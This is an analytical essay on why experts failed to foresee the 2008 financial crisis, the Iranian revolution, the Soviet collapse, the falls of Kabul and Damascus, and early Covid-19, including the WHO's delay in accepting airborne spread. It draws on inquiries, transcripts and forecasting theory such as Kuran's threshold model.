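The crisis discredited Kohn's belief that firms would restrain themselves. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he was in shocked disbelief that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. But the crisis did not confirm everything Rajan had said about pay. The heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the investment banks that collapsed, held large stakes in their firms and lost most of that wealth. Having their own money at stake had not made them careful enough, and they may simply have misjudged the risk.

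### Roubini at the IMF

In September 2006, a year after Rajan's speech, the New York University economist Nouriel Roubini gave a more specific warning to an audience at the IMF. He predicted a severe fall in US house prices and a deep recession. He said homeowners would default, mortgage securities would lose their value, and the losses could cripple hedge funds, investment banks and the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

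According to an August 2008 New York Times Magazine profile, the moderator joked after Roubini's talk that the audience might need a stiff drink. The economist Anirvan Banerji, who responded to the talk, objected that Roubini had not used a mathematical model and treated him as a habitual pessimist. It was fair to ask whether he was one, because a forecaster who always predicts recessions will eventually be right. But this objection didn't address Roubini's reasons for expecting this recession, and much of what he described happened within two years. The US recession began in December 2007. Still, one correct prediction of an extreme event is weak evidence that someone forecasts well in general, and economists as a group rarely predict recessions.

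### What Federal Reserve officials discussed

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years. The transcripts record what officials said before they knew the outcome. *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) uses them to examine why the committee was so slow to recognise the crisis.

An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, covers meetings from 2000 to 2008. The researchers used topic modelling, in which a computer program finds groups of words that tend to appear together. One group might contain "mortgage", "foreclosure" and "homeowner". This let them measure how much of the discussion each topic took up and whether speakers raised several topics together. They also read the transcripts closely to check the results.

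Macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment across a whole economy, dominated the meetings throughout. The committee discussed housing and financial instruments separately, so members did not trace how foreclosures would affect the securities built out of mortgages, then the firms that held them, and then the wider economy. Even after Lehman failed, members showed surprisingly little awareness that a serious economic collapse was under way. Fligstein and colleagues also found that members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favourably and to treat anomalies as normal or unimportant.

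The committee's job is to set interest rates, so its meetings were understandably filled with macroeconomics. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) found little sign that other parts of the Federal Reserve were watching the financial system instead. The Federal Reserve put out between 1,000 and 1,500 documents a year, and very few discussed risks to the financial system as a whole. The same researchers report on VoxEU that only 12 of 14,253 documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had led the New York Fed to organise a rescue by private banks. Counting mentions of a name is a crude measure, but the case was the obvious precedent.

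Golub and colleagues attribute this neglect to a belief that the Federal Reserve could limit the damage after a crisis had started. Kohn had similarly argued in 2005 that central banks could cushion the newer kinds of market crisis by lowering interest rates and supplying cash. Officials who believe this can accept that a crisis is possible and still see little need to prepare for one.

Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* suggests an explanation nearly opposite to Fligstein's. Its author, an economist, thinks that people trained in monetary economics could readily see how one bank failure might turn a boom into a panic, and that committee members without this training could not. The two accounts may each explain part of the failure. Knowing macroeconomics helps someone see what a panic would do to employment, but not who owns which securities or how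 the owners paid for them. The Levy Institute, an economics research centre in New York State, notes that William Dudley became important to the Federal Reserve's response partly because he knew the markets for these securities. He had recently come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

### The IMF's evaluation and the letter to the Queen

The IMF is supposed to warn its member countries of economic dangers. Its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the IMF's performance from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). According to the office's summary, *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), the IMF's main message in those years was too confident. Even in the summer of 2008, the IMF's management believed that "the US has avoided a hard landing".

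The evaluators, quoted by Tax Research UK (2011), blamed "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" and a general belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. They also blamed incomplete methods of analysis. The IMF's models dealt mainly with traditional macroeconomics and did not capture the risks building up inside the financial system. A column on VoxEU adds that the IMF's views on the United States closely followed the Federal Reserve's. When house prices began to fall, the IMF still expected no serious effect on the financial system.

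Rajan was the IMF's chief economist for much of this period, so the IMF must have had access to his argument. His case supports the evaluators' view that the problem lay partly in how the IMF used what its staff knew. But groupthink is easier to diagnose afterwards, because experts who agree look much the same from inside the meeting whether they turn out to be right or wrong. In their response (IMF, 2011), the IMF's staff listed reforms already under way, including more research on the links between finance and the wider economy. They also said that frank discussion of a country's weaknesses might sometimes have to stay private. An outsider who judges the IMF only by its public statements could therefore miss some of its warnings.

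On a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on her question in June 2009. Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarised the discussion in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. They also wrote that mathematically gifted people had measured risk in separate parts of the financial system and lost sight of the whole. They called this "principally a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" (quoted in Geoffrey M. Hodgson's *Letter to the Queen*).

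A week later the Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) rejected that conclusion. It blamed the economics profession, which it said had become arrogant and narrow and expected its members to conform. The hostile reaction to Rajan partly supports this, but he was a prominent economist himself, and leading central bankers had invited him to speak.

### The fall in house prices and the run on short-term funding

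By the summer of 2008, US house prices had been falling for two years. Several economists, including Roubini and Robert Shiller of Yale, had warned of a fall well in advance. Officials could not deny the fall by then, but they underestimated the damage it would do to the financial system.

Much of that damage came from a run. In a traditional bank run, savers rush to withdraw their deposits, and governments had largely stopped such runs by insuring deposits. But investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman had few ordinary depositors. They paid for many of their securities with very short-term loans, often overnight, and used the securities as collateral. Lenders lent slightly less than the collateral was worth, and the difference, known as the haircut, protected them if prices fell.

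Suppose a firm has $3 billion of its own money and lenders demand a haircut of 3 per cent. It can hold $100 billion of securities by borrowing $97 billion. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 10 per cent, the same $3 billion supports only $30 billion of securities, and the firm has to sell the other $70 billion even though it has not yet lost anything. Its sales push prices down, which causes losses at other firms and makes their lenders nervous too. Lenders who can't tell which securities contain bad mortgages may refuse them all.

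The run then spread to money market funds, which many savers treated as if they were as safe as bank accounts. Rajan had described how, in 1994, several of these funds nearly fell below their standard value of $1 a share, an event he called virtually unthinkable for a supposedly riskless fund. On 16 September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, which held Lehman's debt, fell below $1 a share. Investors pulled money out of similar funds, which had been major lenders to banks and other companies.

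Almost nobody had described this sequence in advance. Rajan came closest. He foresaw that uncertainty about who had made losses could stop banks from lending to each other, and he wanted supervisors to look beyond ordinary banks. But he did not single out investment banks' overnight borrowing, and housing was only one of his examples. Roubini was more accurate about housing and the recession and named several institutions that would get into trouble, but he too said little about how a run on their funding would work.

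Officials also lacked some of the facts they needed. In January 2008 Dudley told the committee that there was "quite a bit of cloudiness" about the condition of the monoline insurers, companies that guaranteed bonds against default. They sold disaster insurance, as Rajan had described. The Levy Institute found in the transcripts that in June, three months after the run that destroyed Bear Stearns, a supervisor at the New York Fed told the committee that it still had no hard numbers on what the run had consisted of. These gaps make it harder to blame officials for failing to predict the run in detail, but Rajan had called for more data on these risks in 2005.

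## The fall of the Shah and the end of the Soviet Union

American analysts watching Iran in 1978 had a harder problem than Federal Reserve officials had in 2008, who could have asked firms for better data. The analysts needed to know how much danger millions of Iranians were willing to face to overthrow the Shah, and many of those Iranians did not know themselves.

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had reigned since 1941 and was an important American ally. Protests against him began in late 1977 and grew through the following year. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation" (quoted in Moscoe 2014, *Iran 1978-1979*). Five months later the Shah flew into exile, and his government fell in February 1979.

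American officials disagreed that summer. Adamick, a major at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that the government would "probably be able to handle the situation". But *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* cites a CIA paper of 8 August 1978 which suggested that change was coming soon. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the Morning Summary, a daily government intelligence bulletin, had reported in January that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, when he had put down an uprising by force. By May the National Intelligence Daily was reporting little room for compromise between the two sides. After the Shah imposed martial law in September, both publications reported that he seemed to have recovered his self-confidence.

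### Beliefs that only a crisis could disprove

The CIA asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out what had gone wrong, and paired him with John Devlin, one of its senior analysts. The National Security Archive (2019) credits Jervis with most of the writing. In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) judged the analysts by the information they had between mid-1977 and early November 1978, when the CIA concluded that the Shah might fall.

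The CIA's analysts had little information about Iran. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, recalls that two analysts covered the country's politics and two covered its economy, and that the two pairs seldom talked to each other. Almost no American officials in Iran spoke good Persian. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, spread his message on cassettes that circulated freely. The CIA's lead analyst told colleagues in Tehran where in the bazaar they might find the cassettes, but headquarters received only one. Nobody interviewed an ordinary protester. Devlin and Jervis thought it clear in retrospect that millions of Iranians hated the Shah, but they found the word "hate" only once in the official documents, in a report about one ayatollah's feelings towards another.

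The analysts filled the gaps with two beliefs: that the Shah would use force if the unrest became serious, and that his opponents would split. Both were reasonable, since he had used force in 1963 and the opposition ranged from clerics to secular liberals. But, as Devlin and Jervis point out, almost nothing could count against either belief until the regime was already in danger. If the Shah tolerated one demonstration, he might still crush the next, and opponents who had stayed united so far might still split. The analysts even took his restraint as a sign that the unrest wasn't serious.

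A hypothetical example shows how slowly such a belief weakens. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that the Shah would use massive force if he had to. Suppose also that a Shah willing to do so would still not crack down on a typical protest 95 per cent of the time, and that an unwilling Shah never would. After ten protests without a crackdown, the analyst should still be 84 per cent sure.

The Shah's behaviour and American policy were better evidence than the count of protests. The Shah had wavered all year, visitors found him depressed and uncertain, and he said that his promise to liberalise ruled out widespread repression. The United States was also urging him to use as little force as possible. When Jervis asked the analysts how this fitted their expectation of a crackdown, they were startled and said they had not noticed the conflict. They were not allowed to comment on American policy.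 Their expectation of a crackdown also conflicted with their belief that the opposition would split, because a crackdown would probably unite the opposition and waiting for a split would make a crackdown harder.

Devlin and Jervis thought the analysts should have warned readers that any evidence against these beliefs would come very late, and should have been less confident themselves for that reason. They did not think the analysts should have known that the Shah would fall. During the period, the analysts produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. They spent most of their effort on short items about the latest events. Because the unrest grew gradually, they could absorb each report without revising their general view. The inquiry suggested that an analyst who had fallen into a coma in autumn 1977 and woken the next summer would have been amazed by the change.

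Past false alarms had also made the analysts cautious about predicting the Shah's fall. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the US intelligence agencies had jointly estimated that he probably could not survive. By 1978 he had outlasted many of the people who had predicted his fall, which seemed a good reason to discount such predictions.

The mistake may have been reasonable, because Iran was a very unusual case. Devlin and Jervis could think of no other recent case in which a mass uprising overthrew an established regime whose security forces were large, united and loyal. Unarmed crowds usually stop gathering after soldiers have fired on them once or twice, but the Iranians kept coming back. The inquiry found it unlikely that the analysts could have recognised the extreme danger much before September. As far as Jervis knows, no other country was deeply alarmed much before November, and academic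 experts did no better.

In *New Evidence and New Methods for Analyzing the Iranian Revolution* (2021), Connelly, Hicks, Jervis and colleagues checked part of this by using computers to analyse the traffic and tone of American diplomatic cables. They found that officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how severe the situation was until it was too late, while other events distracted officials in Washington.

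A few people did take the danger seriously, including the State Department's country director for Iran, but Devlin and Jervis were reluctant to credit them with better judgement. The pessimists differed from the optimists mostly in their long-standing opinion of the Shah, and Devlin and Jervis suspected that many of the pessimists had wrongly predicted his fall before. They also complained that the CIA investigated only disasters it had missed. Unless it also studied the governments that it had expected to fall but that survived, it could not tell whether its analysts were generally too complacent.

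### Three forecasts of Soviet collapse

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. At least three writers had predicted its end in print, for different reasons.

Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?* in 1969. He argued that the bureaucracy cared only about keeping power and had become too rigid to reform itself, while the educated middle class depended too much on the state to replace it. He expected a long war with China to exhaust the regime between 1980 and 1985. Eastern Europe would then break away, Germany would reunite, and nations such as the Ukrainians and the Baltic peoples would leave the union. Most of those changes happened within about six years of his deadline, but without the war. He was also wrong about reform. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985,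 attempted extensive reforms, which helped bring the system down.

Amalrik wrote that his essay should interest Western specialists the way a talking fish would interest an ichthyologist. According to the historian Walter Laqueur, Western readers admired it as literature, but hardly anyone took it as a prediction. The Soviet authorities sent Amalrik to a labour camp.

The French demographer and historian Emmanuel Todd was 25 when he published *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall") in 1976. He distrusted Soviet economic statistics and looked for figures that the government had not thought to falsify. The most striking was infant mortality, which normally falls in an industrial country at peace. It rose from about 23 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to about 28 in 1974, before the government stopped publishing the figure. Todd predicted that the Soviet system would collapse in ten, twenty or thirty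 years, a wide range, and it collapsed after fifteen. Specialists took the mortality figures more seriously than the forecast. American demographers documented the rise in 1980, but others later traced part of it to better recording of deaths in Central Asia, so Todd's best-known evidence was weaker than it looked.

Randall Collins, an American sociologist, forecast the collapse of the Soviet Union using a theory of how empires grow and decline. According to the theory, a state on the edge of a region has an advantage because it has fewer borders to defend. As it expands, it loses this advantage, gains more enemies and has to send its armies further. It is overextended when it tries to hold land beyond another people's heartland. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had troops from Germany to the Chinese border and faced richer rivals. Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, reports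 that Collins presented his forecast in 1980, when Americans were more inclined to expect defeat in the Cold War, and that he expected the collapse in 30 to 50 years, between 2010 and 2030. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, at least 19 years earlier than he forecast.

Some sociologists later doubted whether Collins had made the prediction beforehand. In an online discussion, Sanderson (1995) confirmed that Collins had written it around 1980 and published it in a book in 1986, but added that it might have been luck. Hall, in *On collapse of USSR*, recalls Collins's view that a rival school, the world-systems theorists, should have reached the same conclusion. In Hall's summary, many of them were too attached to the left to be critical enough.

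All three forecasters saw real weaknesses, but they were wrong or vague about the date or the trigger. One success each is also too little evidence to measure their skill, which is why the psychologist Philip Tetlock later scored political experts on thousands of forecasts.

### What Western specialists did report

Defenders of Western specialists on the Soviet Union argue that the specialists had reported its decline for years and missed only when and how it would collapse. A good deal of evidence supports this reply to the usual charge that they failed to notice the decline. In 1977 the CIA forecast a marked slowdown in Soviet growth. Other specialists described falling consumption and worsening social conditions, and some expected popular unrest by the mid-1980s. In April 1991 the CIA's Soviet analysts warned that the system was breaking down and that hardliners were preparing for a possible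 coup. The coup came in August and failed, and the union dissolved four months later.

The defence is only partly convincing. The CIA appears to have overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, and most of those who described the decline still assumed that the government could contain the results. Experts had made much the same assumption about the Shah. Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so experts had reason to expect them to do it again, but in 1989 Gorbachev chose not to.

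Economic decline alone is also a weak predictor of whether a regime will fall. Cuba and North Korea suffered far worse slumps in the 1990s, and both governments survived. A specialist who took the Soviet figures to mean that collapse was certain would have been right about the Soviet Union, but the same reasoning would have failed for Cuba and North Korea. In 1985, a specialist could defensibly have reported the Soviet decline and given collapse a modest probability. Few specialists gave any probability, so nobody can tell how many held that view.

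### Kuran's theory of surprising revolutions

In *Now out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) argued that surprise is a normal part of revolutions. People who dislike their government often hide their opinion because speaking out is dangerous. Kuran calls this preference falsification, and it misleads both dissenters and rulers, because both see a crowd of apparent supporters. Even when communist governments ran honest opinion polls, they kept the results secret. A Czechoslovak bulletin of poll results warned researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

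In an earlier paper, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, put the idea in mathematical form. Each person privately favours the opposition to some degree x, between 0 and 1, and expects a share S of the population to back it openly. One person's choice has almost no effect on who governs, so people weigh only what they personally gain or lose by taking a side. They back the opposition in public when

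F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and each grows as that side gets bigger. N is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views. In the simplest version, where all the functions rise one for one and the two rewards start from the same level, the condition becomes S > 1 − x. Someone whose preference for the opposition is x = 0.8 will then join once more than 20 per cent of people have. Kuran calls the share at which a person switches sides their threshold.

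In his 1991 article, Kuran imagines ten people whose thresholds for open protest are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests whatever the others do. One protester is 10 per cent of the group, and everyone else needs at least 20 per cent, so nobody joins.

If one of the two people with a threshold of 20 per cent had a threshold of 10 instead, that person would join the first protester, and two protesters make 20 per cent. This would bring in the person whose threshold is still 20, three protesters would bring in the person at 30, and so on until nine people were protesting. The tenth would not join, because his threshold is 100 per cent, which could be met only if he were already protesting.

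The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46 per cent. A much larger change in opinion might have no visible effect. If the four people with the highest thresholds had each become ten points more willing to protest, the average would have dropped to 43, but there would still be one protester. An observer who could measure the average perfectly would learn little about whether a revolution was coming, because the outcome depends on the exact thresholds. Devlin and Jervis had noted that people often don't know how far they will go until the moment comes.

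The best evidence for Kuran's argument is that revolutions also surprise revolutionaries, who have every reason to find out how weak the government is. Khomeini declared in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in spring 1978, Kuran reports, he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told a Swiss audience that people his age would be dead before revolution came to Russia.

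Ordinary participants were no better informed. In early 1990 Kuran had a question added to a survey of East Germans, asking whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise, even though hindsight bias should have made people more likely to say they had expected it.

Critics can object that nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so the theory fits almost any outcome. It can explain a government's fall by its subjects' hidden anger, and its survival by slightly different thresholds. In 1995 Collins argued against Kuran that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data, and gave his Soviet forecast as an example. But that forecast concerned a trend over decades, while Kuran's theory concerns the moment when people stop hiding their views, so both could be right. *When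 Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* tested the mechanism in a more detailed computer model. Cascades of protest were possible but rare in the model, and their likelihood depended on how much citizens knew about the state of the whole system.

If Kuran is right, even well-informed observers with good judgement will sometimes miss a collapse. In *Explaining the Unexpected*, Walters and Howard (2014) similarly say that scholars could not be expected to predict the events of 1989 or the Arab uprisings of 2011, though they fault political scientists for being poorly prepared to explain them afterwards.

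A confident dismissal is still unjustified under this theory, because an analyst who knows that people are hiding their opinions has a reason to be less sure that a quiet country is stable. In August 1978 the CIA could have said that it didn't know how many Iranians would join the protests. Instead it said that Iran was not even in a prerevolutionary situation, which it didn't know enough to claim.

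### Kabul and Damascus

In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that American troops would leave Afghanistan. That month US intelligence agencies warned publicly that the Afghan government would struggle to hold off the Taliban without outside support. On 8 July Biden said it was "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, days after officials had begun telling reporters that the city might fall within 90 days.

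The State Department's review of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, released in 2023, found that senior officials had given too little thought to worst-case scenarios and how quickly they might happen. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded that the decision to withdraw was the single most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse, because it destroyed the soldiers' morale. The Taliban offered local commanders terms for surrender, and each commander who accepted gave the next one less reason to fight. Officials had recognised the danger but badly misjudged its speed, which was a less serious error than the one over Iran.

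Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, looked secure for longer. He had survived more than a decade of civil war, and other governments had begun to treat him as the winner. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023, and Italy named an ambassador to Damascus in July 2024. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in the north and took Aleppo within days. Observers knew that the war in Ukraine was occupying Assad's Russian allies and that Israel had weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. But they could not see how few of his soldiers would still fight. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December and fled to Moscow four days later.

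## Covid-19 and how it spreads

Several governments had rehearsed a pandemic before Covid-19 appeared, whereas hardly anyone had planned for the fall of the Shah. In 2016 British officials practised for a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for one. In 2019 American agencies ran Crimson Contagion, in which an imaginary influenza from China killed 586,000 Americans. That October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners held Event 201, an exercise in which a fictional new coronavirus killed 65 million people in 18 months.

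Six days after Event 201, the same centre helped publish the Global Health Security Index, which graded 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). Snopes' *Did Fauci Warn Trump in 2017 That a ‘Surprise Outbreak’ Was Coming?* (2020) reports that Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, said in January 2017 that the incoming president would "no doubt" face a surprise outbreak.

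Many experts played down the Covid-19 outbreak in January and February 2020, although they had not dismissed pandemics in general. In March the World Health Organization (WHO) denied that the new virus was airborne. In the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020), published in February, the author praised the head of the WHO for warning two years earlier of an epidemic that might kill 100 million people. The author added, correctly at the time, that the current outbreak was "nowhere near the scale" he had described.

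### Warnings and reassurances in early 2020

On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. The table lists some British assessments alongside the number of cases reported worldwide by then. The case counts come from the witness statement that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

| Date in 2020 | Reported cases | Assessment |
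|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 42 | NERVTAG, a committee that advises the government on new respiratory viruses, rates the risk to the UK as very low |
| 21 January | 282 | Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh, writes of "a very significant likelihood of this going global" |
| 28 January | 4,593 | Whitty warns the prime minister's office against both overreaction and underreaction |
| 27–28 February | 83,351 | SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, adopts a worst case in which 80 per cent of people catch the virus and 1 per cent of them die |

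Woolhouse described his reasoning at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 25 January he took the WHO's central estimates that each infected person infected two others and that 4 per cent of cases died. He estimated that almost half the British population would catch the virus in about a year. Half of 67 million people is about 33 million, and 4 per cent of those is 1.3 million deaths, in a country where about 600,000 people die in a normal year. Woolhouse, who said his undergraduates could have done the calculation, told Scotland's chief medical officer that the death rate could triple and that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

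He had first checked his view with two other specialists. Jeremy Farrar, director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, replied that the virus would spread worldwide and probably already had. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London fully agreed, and said he and Farrar had told Whitty and the government's chief scientific adviser the same thing the night before.

On 29 January Whitty told ministers that there was a 10 per cent chance of the worst case, which he thought would resemble a severe influenza pandemic. Fermi had given the same figure for a chain reaction in 1939, and Woolhouse responded much as Rabi had. He told the Inquiry that, whether or not he was 10 per cent confident in the worst case, he was "100% confident the government should be paying attention". He also thought a pandemic of some kind was far more likely than 10 per cent. On 4 February Whitty told the prime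 minister, Boris Johnson, that a pandemic might well kill between 100,000 and 300,000 people in the UK. More than 200,000 eventually died.

American officials sounded calmer. Shortly before the Super Bowl on 2 February, Fauci told a television interviewer that "right now the risk to Americans is really low", as transcribed in Grabien's *Dr. Fauci on Coronavirus*. The country had five known cases, all linked to travel. On 17 February he spoke to the editorial board of USA Today, whose headline called the risk "minuscule". But according to the Tribune Chronicle's *As Trump played down virus, health experts' alarm grew* (2020), he also told the board that clinics in five cities would soon test patients with flu-like symptoms, and that if they found the virus spreading unnoticed, "we've got a problem". On 29 February he still called the risk low and saw no need for people to change their daily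 habits. *Trump Misquotes Fauci on Coronavirus Threat* (2020) points out that he also said this could change and there could be a major outbreak.

### Which reassurances were reasonable

NERVTAG's rating of 13 January was reasonable. China had reported 41 cases and Thailand one, and nobody outside China had good evidence that the virus passed easily between people. Whitty told the Inquiry that he hears of several potentially serious outbreaks every month and that most of them disappear or come under control. Of two earlier coronaviruses, SARS killed about 800 people in 2003 before health workers stopped it, and MERS, first identified in 2012, never spread easily outside hospitals and households. Between 2005 and the end of 2019 the WHO declared five international health emergencies, for influenza, polio, Zika and two outbreaks of Ebola. Whitty said that only the influenza was a potentially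 significant threat to the UK.

The 2009 swine flu also gave experts a reason to distrust alarming numbers, because early estimates of its fatality rate had been far too high. In January 2020 Woolhouse worried that he was repeating the mistake, and to some extent he was. The estimated fatality rate for Covid-19 eventually fell from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent as mild cases came to light, so one of the two main numbers in his warning was about four times too high. He says the pandemic was less severe than the worst case he had feared. His warning was still right about what mattered for planning.

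Many of the reassurances were about the risk at that moment, which Whitty defends as the proper purpose of such ratings. But reassurances of this kind are nearly impossible to refute and of little help to anyone deciding what to prepare for. If cases double every four days, they grow about 180-fold in a month, so the risk can be low on the day an official describes it and very high before a factory delivers the first order of masks.

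The reassurances became harder to defend in February. SAGE had concluded on 22 January that each case was very probably infecting more than one other person, and by the end of January there was some weak evidence that people could pass on the virus before they felt ill. SARS had been controllable largely because infected people could not spread it before they felt ill. Low case counts also meant little where few people were being tested. By 28 February the UK had found only 20 cases, but travellers from France, Spain and Italy had been bringing in the virus unnoticed for about two weeks.

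Fauci later told KFF Health News that scientists could not have predicted how dangerous the virus would become from the information they had in January. He is right that they could not have forecast this confidently. But Woolhouse asked only for preparation in his emails, and stressed that they were "NOT a prediction". Few officials put numbers on their expectations, although researchers later collected and scored experts' forecasts of cases.

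In November 2025 Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* and put most of the blame on the UK's four governments. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, quotes the report as blaming Johnson's slowness partly on "his optimism that it would amount to nothing". According to the BBC, Dominic Cummings, who was Johnson's chief adviser in February 2020, replied that the Inquiry had hidden how wrong the scientists were. The emails count against the broadest form of his complaint, because Farrar and Ferguson both sat on SAGE and saw the danger in January. But Woolhouse thought SAGE's minutes failed to convey how worried they were. A minister who read only the minutes could have believed the experts were fairly calm.

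### The WHO and airborne spread

People release droplets of many sizes when they breathe, talk and cough. Large ones fall to the ground nearby, while small ones, known as aerosols, float and can build up in a closed room. Keeping a metre or two apart should protect people fairly well if large droplets cause most infections, but if aerosols do, people also need ventilation and close-fitting masks.

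On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted, as a "FACT", that Covid-19 was not airborne. Its accompanying fact check, *Coronavirus* (2020), said the droplets carrying the virus were "too heavy to hang in the air". This was the strongest grade of dismissal, and the WHO labelled the opposite view misinformation.

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that on 11 February the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters the virus was airborne, then apologised for using "the military word". Experts planning for biological weapons routinely treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until they have firm evidence that it is not. As a precaution, British health agencies had also provisionally classed the new virus as an airborne disease in January. They dropped its high-risk classification on 19 March.

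In July 2020, 239 scientists from 32 countries urged the WHO to recognise that small particles could infect people. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, an analysis of Canadian news coverage, notes that the WHO found their evidence unconvincing. Later that month the WHO conceded that airborne spread was possible, and in November it began to promote ventilation. In April 2021 it accepted that aerosols were important, and in December 2021 it finally used the word "airborne" on a page of its website.

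### Why airborne spread needed more proof

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the WHO's position back more than a century. For most of history, physicians blamed epidemics on miasma, or foul air. In the nineteenth century, researchers showed that cholera spread through water, childbed fever on doctors' hands and malaria through mosquitoes, and airborne infection began to look like a superstition that science had overcome.

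Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, completed the reversal in a 1910 book. He argued that people caught most diseases by touch or from droplets sprayed at close range. He had found little evidence for infection through the air and treated this as a reason to discard the idea. He also had a practical motive. He wrote that people who believed the air itself was dangerous could not be taught to avoid close contact.

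Chapin reasoned that large droplets must be responsible because people infect those nearest to them. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, as cigarette smoke is thickest beside the smoker. Alexander Langmuir, later the chief epidemiologist at what became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, made the same mistake when he studied crowded military barracks. He treated the fall in illness when soldiers had more space as evidence for droplets, although both theories predicted it.

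A mistake about particle size made matters worse. WHO's scientific brief *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (29 March 2020) used 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as the dividing line between droplets and the smaller particles that float. In 1934 the engineer William Wells had put the boundary near 100 microns, and a droplet that size weighs 8,000 times as much as a 5-micron one. In still air, a 5-micron droplet takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, and even a 30-micron one takes about a minute. Jimenez and colleagues trace the wrong figure to research on tuberculosis, whose bacteria must get deep into the lungs to cause infection. Only particles smaller than about 5 microns can do that, and later writers seem to have confused this limit with the size at which droplets fall.

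Airborne spread therefore had to meet a higher standard of proof than spread by large droplets. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, Wells and two colleagues piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, while none did in a second group whose air passed under germ-killing ultraviolet light. Their results, published in 1962, persuaded other scientists. Specialists accepted measles and chickenpox as airborne only in the 1980s, after people had caught them without sharing a room with a patient. Meanwhile, nobody had directly shown that large droplets were the main route for any disease. In 2020 a review commissioned by the WHO looked for live virus in air samples, a test that tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox had never passed either.

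Several of the people who wrote this history had campaigned against the WHO's position, including Lidia Morawska, who led the July appeal, so it is one side's account of the dispute. Whitty gave the Inquiry a milder account, saying that evidence for aerosols built up gradually and that scientists still disagree about their exact share of infections. This helps explain why the WHO took so long to accept airborne spread, but not why it flatly denied it at first. CATA (2025), a group that campaigned for better protection from airborne infection, argues that officials let worries about mask supply influence what they said about the science. If so, the denial was partly a decision about rationing masks. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* points instead to the WHO's advisers, most of them hospital clinicians whose work had little to do with the physics of aerosols.

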